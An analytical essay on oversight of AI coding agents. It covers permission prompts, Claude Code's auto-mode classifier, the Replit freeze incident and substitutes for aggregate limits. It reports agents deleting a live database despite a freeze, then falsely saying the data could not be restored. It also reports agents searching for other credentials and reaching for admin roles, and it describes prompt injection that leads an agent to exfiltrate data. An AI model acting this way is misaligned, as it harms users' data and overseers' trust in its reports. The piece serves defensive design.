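Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). At that rate, the user in the example would refuse six requests a day. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, since most commands are safe, just as doctors are often right to override alerts. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. A plan describes a whole job before it starts, which gives the user more to judge than a single command does. Part of the difference is probably unrelated to safety, because users also reject plans to ask for better ones.

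Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published figures imply these combinations:

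| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' approval to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A user with 200 requests a day would reach the fiftieth request a quarter of the way through the day. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so people working on their own projects might be more careful, but they would need to be far more careful to match the classifier.

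The classifier did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. An earlier version missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

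The classifier's quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which reviews only the flagged actions, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With 200 harmless actions a day, the first stage alone would raise 17 false alarms, and the two stages together would raise fewer than one. A developer could send the first stage's flags to a person instead, which would take under ten minutes a day. Whether this would be safer depends on whether people read 17 requests much more carefully than 200, which the experiment did not test.

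### What experienced users do

Anthropic's study of autonomy looked at interactive Claude Code sessions of people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.)

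Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work. That is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or supply technical information it lacked. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But some of the rise would happen even if people paid no more attention, because users without prompts have to interrupt to stop a bad step that they could refuse at the prompt in manual mode. Experienced users may also set harder tasks.

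The study does not show whether people interrupted in time to prevent harm. It also dates from before the default changed, when users had to choose to stop approving actions. That choice was some evidence of how much they trusted the agent. New users now start without routine prompts, whether or not they have reason to trust it.

The agent can also stop itself to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. Auto mode now encourages the agent to keep working without such questions, which removes some of this protection along with the permission prompts.

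Many users had already turned off some or all approvals. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and that 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. For them, auto mode adds a check where there was little or none. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

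### The freeze that Replit's agent ignored

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr.

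The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he tried anyway and succeeded. When he asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked after its queries came back empty, according to Fortune (2025). That reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible but wrong account of its behaviour, and this one had just been wrong about whether the data could be restored.

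The deletion was possible because Replit used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised, and the agent could write to it. The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze, while The Register links them to data the agent had invented. In either case, repeating an instruction did not remove the agent's write access. Knight Capital's $2 million limit had the same weakness, since nothing connected it to the orders.

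An instruction affects what an agent tries to do but, unlike a permission, does not normally limit what it can do. In Claude Code's auto mode, an instruction such as "don't push" works partly like a permission, because a classifier blocks matching actions, even ones it would normally allow. But the program shortens long conversations to save space, and if it drops the message, the restriction is lost. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule.

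Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was separating development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically", Tom's Hardware reported. He also promised better ways to restore data and a mode for planning with the agent without risking users' code.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database reach the live one only when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval.

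If the agent ignored a freeze today, it could still wipe the development database, but customers' records would survive. A user might still skip the warning and approve a change that deletes a column of live data. The published app can also write to the live database, so a bug in code the agent wrote could delete records. SaaStr pointed out that a planning mode does not enforce a code freeze, because the user can still be in another mode.

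Replit's change protects only its own customers. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted another organisation's entire live database. *Five Key Considerations for Securing Agentic AI* (Pironti, 2026) calls this the PocketOS incident.

### Why a total is hard to cap

Most trading controls have a counterpart for coding agents. Deny rules work like hard blocks, and the return to manual approval after repeated blocks resembles a throttle. Stopping a session is like using a kill switch, though it may leave a job half done. The aggregate limit, which would have contained Knight's loss, is much harder to copy.

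A broker can add up orders because they share units of price and quantity. An order for 1,000 shares at $50 and another for 200 shares at $250 come to $100,000. A coding agent's actions have no such common unit, so limiting their number is a poor way to limit harm. A cap of 100 deletions would stop an agent from deleting 10,000 temporary files, which may do no harm, but would let it delete the only copy of an encryption key, which could make a company's customer data unreadable. A cap of 50 messages would prevent the nuisance of 500 meeting reminders but allow a single message that sends a client list to a competitor.

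Scoring each action for severity does not solve the problem. To compare flagged sessions, Anthropic scored actions from 0, for a reversible change to local files, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7. These scores can rank actions, but adding them would be meaningless, since ten actions that score 1 do less harm than leaking all of a company's source code.

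A firm could instead try to estimate the expected loss from each action and cap the daily total. If each of 200 daily actions had a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss, the expected loss would be $10 an action, or $2,000 a day. But the firm would have to guess both the probability and the size of the loss, whereas a broker can check a share's price against the market at any moment. If the true probability were 100 times higher, the firm might not find out until the loss occurred.

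A running total would also miss small actions that do harm only in combination, such as reading a confidential file and then posting on a public website.

Money is an imperfect measure of risk in trading too, since $1 million of a steady stock is safer than $1 million of a volatile one. Brokers use dollar limits anyway because they are simple and catch large errors. Crude counts can also catch large errors by a coding agent when its actions are alike. At Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are small groups of programs running on shared machines. The classifier caught it, but a cap of 20 pods per command would have caught it too, without judging what the user wanted. A firm can therefore apply aggregate limits like those in trading to particular kinds of action, but it cannot combine them into one figure for everything an agent does.

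### Substitutes for an aggregate limit

Firms can use several other controls instead. The Replit incident shows how much they differ.

| Control | What it limits | Effect on the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Money the agent uses | None |
| Rate limit | Similar actions in a given time | Depends on what it counts |
| Reversible actions | How long damage lasts | Would not prevent it, but allows recovery |
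| Narrow credentials | What the agent can reach | Would prevent it |

Spending caps suit agents that rent computers or buy services. In three and a half days, Lemkin ran up $607.70 in charges beyond his $25-a-month plan, which a cap could have stopped. Deleting a database costs almost nothing, so a cap would not have protected his data.

A rate limit works best against repeated actions. It could stop an agent that deletes files one by one, but a single command can empty a database table. To prevent that, the limit would have to count the records affected instead of the commands, and the database would have to enforce it.

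Making actions reversible reduces the need for approval. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit project files without a classifier check because version control, which keeps earlier copies of code, lets the user review and undo the edits. In Anthropic's sample from its developer platform, only 0.8% of agent actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, 200 actions a day would include one or two irreversible ones, and reading only those requests would take less than a minute, compared with 100 minutes for all 200. The share at a particular firm could be quite different, because the sample covered many kinds of agent and Claude classified the actions. To request approval only for irreversible actions, the program would also have to identify them before they happened.

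Restoring data also has limits. If an agent deletes a database at 11:00 and the firm restores the 9:00 version, it loses two hours of customers' entries. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on its Core plan get seven days of history for a live database, so they cannot use it to undo damage they notice on the eighth day. A backup also cannot recall a confidential file the agent has sent to a stranger.

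Narrow credentials give an agent access only to what its task requires, such as a read-only copy of a database. They fail if the agent can get broader ones. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent got a login error and began searching the computer for other access tokens. In another case, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. So the user also has to keep other credentials away from the agent and stop it from granting itself new ones.

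The software developer Simon Willison favours this approach. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests do not make people safe, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. None of 720 such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode in an outside test that the company commissioned, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. For example, he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run an ordinary-looking setup program that secretly sends out the user's data. In a sandbox with no private data and no network access, the program would have nothing valuable to steal and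 no way to send it.

An agent without access to live systems cannot repair one that breaks at night. A firm could give the agent a credential that covers one database and expires after an hour. An engineer would then decide once what the agent could reach, instead of approving each command while the system was down. During that hour the agent could still delete the database it was meant to repair, so the firm would need a recent backup that the credential did not cover.
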